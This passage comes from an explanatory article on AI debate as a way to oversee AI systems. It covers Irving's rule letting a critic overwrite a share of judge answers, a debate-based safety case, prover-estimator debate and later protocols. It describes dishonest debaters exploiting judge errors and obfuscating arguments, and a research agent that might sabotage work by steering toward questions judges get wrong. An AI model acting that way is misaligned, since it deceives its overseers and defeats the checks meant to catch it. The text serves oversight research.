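Irving restricts this to cases where the developer doesn't know where judges go wrong. If the developer does know, other methods may be able to handle those errors.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

In Irving's version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Before they argue, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as rejected. If the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other. The rejected questions can make up at most a share ε of *μ*.

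This works because Bob could correct every answer the judge gets wrong. By assumption, those answers fit within his allowance. Alice then can't win by relying on the judge's errors. Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice needs a case that holds whichever answers he overwrites within that allowance. Irving states that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such a case exists.

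Suppose ε is 0.01 and each question has a weight of 0.001 in *μ*, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. In the first four rows of the table, the claim is true and the correct answer to every question supports it. In the last row, the claim is false and only 15 of the 30 correct answers support it. Alice needs more than half of the answers to support the claim.

| Alice's case | Judge's answers for Alice | Left after Bob overwrites | Result |
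|---|---|---|---|
| True, 1 question | 1 | 0 | Alice loses |
| True, 30 questions, judge always right | 30 | 20 | Alice wins |
| True, 30 questions, judge wrong on 10 | 20 | 10 | Alice loses |
| True, 41 questions, judge wrong on 10 | 31 | 21 | Alice wins |
| False, 30 questions, judge wrong on 10 | 25 | 15 | Alice loses |

A case for a true claim fails if it rests on a single question. A majority of 30 questions survives Bob's overwriting if the judge answers them all correctly, but not if the judge's errors fall among those 30. Alice needs 41 questions to be sure of winning, because she then keeps a majority even after ten errors by the judge and ten changes by Bob. The last row shows how the developer benefits when the claim is false. The judge's errors would have given Alice 25 of 30 answers, but Bob overwrites ten of them, which leaves her without a majority.

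How the conclusion depends on the questions matters more than how many questions there are. If Alice's case were a chain of 30 steps that all had to hold, Bob could defeat it by overwriting one answer. This rules out many ordinary arguments, including most mathematical proofs, unless Alice can support each step in several independent ways. Rewording one question thirty times doesn't provide independent support if the judge misunderstands every version for the same reason.

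### Which questions count

The share ε means little until the developer specifies which distribution *μ* of questions it applies to. Irving considers both a natural distribution, which might contain the questions people are normally asked, and the induced distribution, which contains the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. The two may be very different.

Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of natural questions. Debaters who learn which kinds of questions judges get wrong could steer every debate towards them, and judges might then be wrong nearly every time. Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions doesn't make debate safe.

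The overwrite rule only partly helps with this. If the developer measures Bob's allowance on the natural distribution, Bob could in principle correct all of the judge's errors, however often they come up, but he would have to know where they are. He could also reject every question of a kind that only debaters ask, since such questions have almost no weight in that distribution. Alice would then lose even when she is right.

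Measuring the share on the induced distribution avoids that problem but makes the assumption much stronger. If training leads debaters to questions on which the judge is wrong 30% of the time, an allowance of 1% lets Bob correct only a small fraction of those errors. The developer can at least observe this distribution by running the trained debaters and collecting the questions they ask, but still won't know how often the judge gets them wrong, and that rate may change as training continues.

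### Using a saved copy of Bob

Asking Bob to choose which questions to reject also creates a practical problem. If each question is a string of 100 zeros and ones, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so he can't write out a decision for each one. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed cross-examination after running debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters kept changing what they had meant by a word. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed argument to rebut, or risk the copies contradicting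 each other. In theory, this lets debate settle problems whose proofs are far too long to write down, because a debater can ask about any part of the proof without seeing the rest.

Under the overwrite rule, the developer starts by saving a copy of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a question, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject it and then resets him, so that his decisions can't depend on how the debate is going. If Cliff rejects the question, Bob can set the answer. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after the copy was made, so each can know what Cliff will do.

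The developer also has to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions. This is fairly easy if the developer can draw questions from *μ*. With a limit of 1%, Cliff should reject at most about 100 out of 10,000 questions, so a Cliff who rejects twice as many as allowed would reject about 200. No human judge needs to answer any of the questions.

Irving points out that Cliff may have to work out a lot in advance, because he must decide which of the judge's answers to distrust before Alice presents her case. Building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree might make this easier. But Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance between branches, because different branches can lead to the same question.

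Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can use only rejection rules that a model of his size can represent. These rules may be enough if the judge's errors follow a simple pattern, such as trusting anything with a citation. But if the errors have no pattern that Bob can learn, he can't correct them all, even when they fit within his allowance. Irving expects that something useful can still be proved in this case, but isn't confident.

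### Can anyone know the error rate?

In a comment on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants the assumption to be testable by experiment, but many important questions have no trusted answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving offers two replies. The first is that spending more can sometimes produce better answers, for example by giving a team of experts more time. If the developer also knows *μ*, they can roughly estimate ε by comparing these answers with the judge's. The sample can be modest. If the judge matches the experts on all of 300 random questions, the developer can be about 95% confident that the two differ on less than 1% of such questions. But the experts may share some of the judge's errors, which would make the estimate too low.

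The second reply is that the developer should raise ε until the debate stops making progress on some necessary task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". The highest ε that still allows useful work may be too low to cover the judges' errors. If debate stops being useful when ε is above 2% and judges are wrong on 5% of questions, the procedure will be unsafe and the developer will get no warning.

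Dai also doubts that many questions have arguments robust enough to survive the overwrite rule. He compares the judge to a machine that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice wants to show that a particular program stops but can't prove it herself, and ε applies to all programs equally. The programs whose behaviour bears on hers are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer, leaving Alice with no reliable answers to support her claim.

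Irving's reply doesn't address this example. The example is persuasive partly because it counts all programs equally. If the distribution contained only questions that come up in the debate, the relevant programs would have much more weight, and Bob couldn't overwrite them all. But the developer would then have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about those programs, which is harder to justify. Human judgments may also differ from Dai's example because many facts about the world leave several kinds of evidence. A claim that a medicine works can be checked against trials, laboratory studies and patient records, whereas there may be no independent evidence of this kind about a program's behaviour.

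Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks researchers need a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skill, and those mistakes may be mostly random, whereas manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A single limit on the share of wrong answers doesn't distinguish between these causes, which makes the assumption simple enough for proofs but leaves out information that could help a developer predict where the errors are.

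### Judge errors in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. Developers train it through debate before and during its use.

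Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The quality of human judgment matters for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic ones. They need two such limits, because a model that imitates human judges would decide most of the debates. One limits how far the human judges are from the truth, and the other limits how far the model is from the judges. The first is needed even if the imitation is perfect, because the model would then reproduce every error that the judges share.

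Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about human judges by running trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts. They see three weaknesses in this approach. Judges may do worse on subjects where nobody can check their verdicts, they may have biases that researchers don't know to look for, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to research questions without value judgments, partly because they expect less bias there. They still think that good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

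One of their suggestions is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Irving's overwrite rule is a more exact version of this idea. It would require judges' errors to stay within a known limit, instead of requiring judges to be reliable on the questions they receive. The developer would still need evidence for that limit.

The fourth claim also allows for a limited share of errors, but by the agent rather than the judge. If 1% of the agent's actions are bad, it will take about ten bad actions in every 1,000, which may be acceptable if effective sabotage requires 50 of them but not if it requires five. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent will use each error to do as much harm as possible. Even if judges rarely make errors, the agent may make them often, because it may have learned to look for the questions that judges get wrong.

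Their final check also depends on whether errors are random or systematic. They propose debating the finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. A flaw that judges miss at random half of the time has about a 3% chance of surviving five debates, but one that they all miss for the same reason will survive all five.

### What prover-estimator debate adds

Buhl and colleagues build their case around a different form of debate, introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). It was designed for another problem, which is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it. For example, Alice might claim that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the possible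 factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't find out which without factoring the number, which may take far more computing power than he has. In the older forms of debate, Bob loses if he can't point to the flaw.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a judge can decide one directly.

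Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and points out that one must be false, so the original claim fails. Alice will probably pick a true claim, on which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she splits that claim into ten as well, his estimate for each part only has to be 1 point off. She gains little, because she can't find a serious mistake in his estimates either.

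The cost is that Alice's arguments must not depend too delicately on any small part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × largest chance that any one answer changes

If 60 of 90 studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority requires 15 of those 60 to be wrong. If the 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 15/60 = 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. By this measure, Alice's case with 30 supporting answers has a *ρ* of 2, but a chain of 30 steps has a *ρ* of 30.

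Stability and Irving's robustness both favour conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, but they protect against different errors. Stability limits the harm from small errors in Bob's estimates, but the proofs treat the judge's final answer as the truth. Suppose Bob correctly gives a false claim a 5% chance of being true, Alice says this is too low, and the judge wrongly accepts the claim. Alice then earns 0.95 out of 1 point for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If judges often make this mistake, training will teach Alice to look for such claims and Bob to give them high probabilities.

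Brown-Cohen and colleagues still want future protocols to protect against systematic human error. Their guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the bound on how much computation Bob needs grows about eightfold with each claim Alice adds to a split. In a July 2026 revision, three of the researchers corrected a mistake in the main theorem's definition of stability.

### Later theory

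*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, in which Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. For example, Alice would lose for arguing that 50 out of 99 papers support her claim, because a single error would overturn that majority. Without this rule, Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding the error.

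If she instead says that 60 out of 90 papers support her, but the majority doesn't, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong. Bob picks one of the 60 at random and has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. They then debate that paper in the same way. If every step has a *ρ* of at most 4 and there are three steps before the judge decides, Bob has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a lie. Over 191 debates, he has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. With 90 claims in each split, checking everything would mean asking the judge 729,000 questions.

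Li and colleagues prove that this works for each question separately, not just on average, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. They also show that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking questions.

But this protocol also assumes that the judge is right, and repeating the debate makes it vulnerable to errors. If the judge is wrong on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The developer could forgive a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only about 1.6% of debates, which is hard to distinguish from an honest Alice's 1%. Something like Irving's rule therefore couldn't be added to the protocol without other changes.

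Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, come closer to Irving's assumption but don't use a second debater. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers it uses are wrong. An AI system first commits cryptographically to a complete list of the questions and the answers it says a judge would give, so it can't change the list later. It then proves that its conclusion follows from the list. Finally, the developer asks a judge a random selection of the questions.

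In one protocol, the developer checks 2/ε questions, or 200 when ε is 0.01. If more than 1% of the listed answers differ from the judge's, the chance that all 200 checked answers match is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Repeating the procedure lowers this chance further. The developer doesn't need to check every answer because a few false ones can't change the result.

This approach partly avoids the problem of choosing *μ*, because the share applies to the questions in the computation itself. But the spot checks can only catch an AI that misreports the judge's answers, not a judge who is wrong. A developer who wants to tolerate both kinds of error has to divide the allowance between them. For example, a computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers could allow 0.5% from the judge and 0.5% from the AI, which would raise the number of checks to 400. The developer would still need to know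 that the judge is wrong on no more than 0.5% of the questions.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgment is error-prone, and a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking more people removes only the errors they don't share. Rephrasing is more promising if the new wording doesn't mislead people in the same way.

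Chen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine which real oversight tasks are robust. Nobody seems to have tested Irving's overwrite rule with human judges. Experiments with human judges have so far measured how often people reach the right verdict at the end of a debate, which is weak evidence of how often they would be wrong on the small questions at the bottom of a long debate. A useful first test would train debaters on problems with trusted answers, collect the small questions they put to judges, and record the share that judges get wrong as training continues. If that share kept rising, no fixed value of ε would be safe for long.
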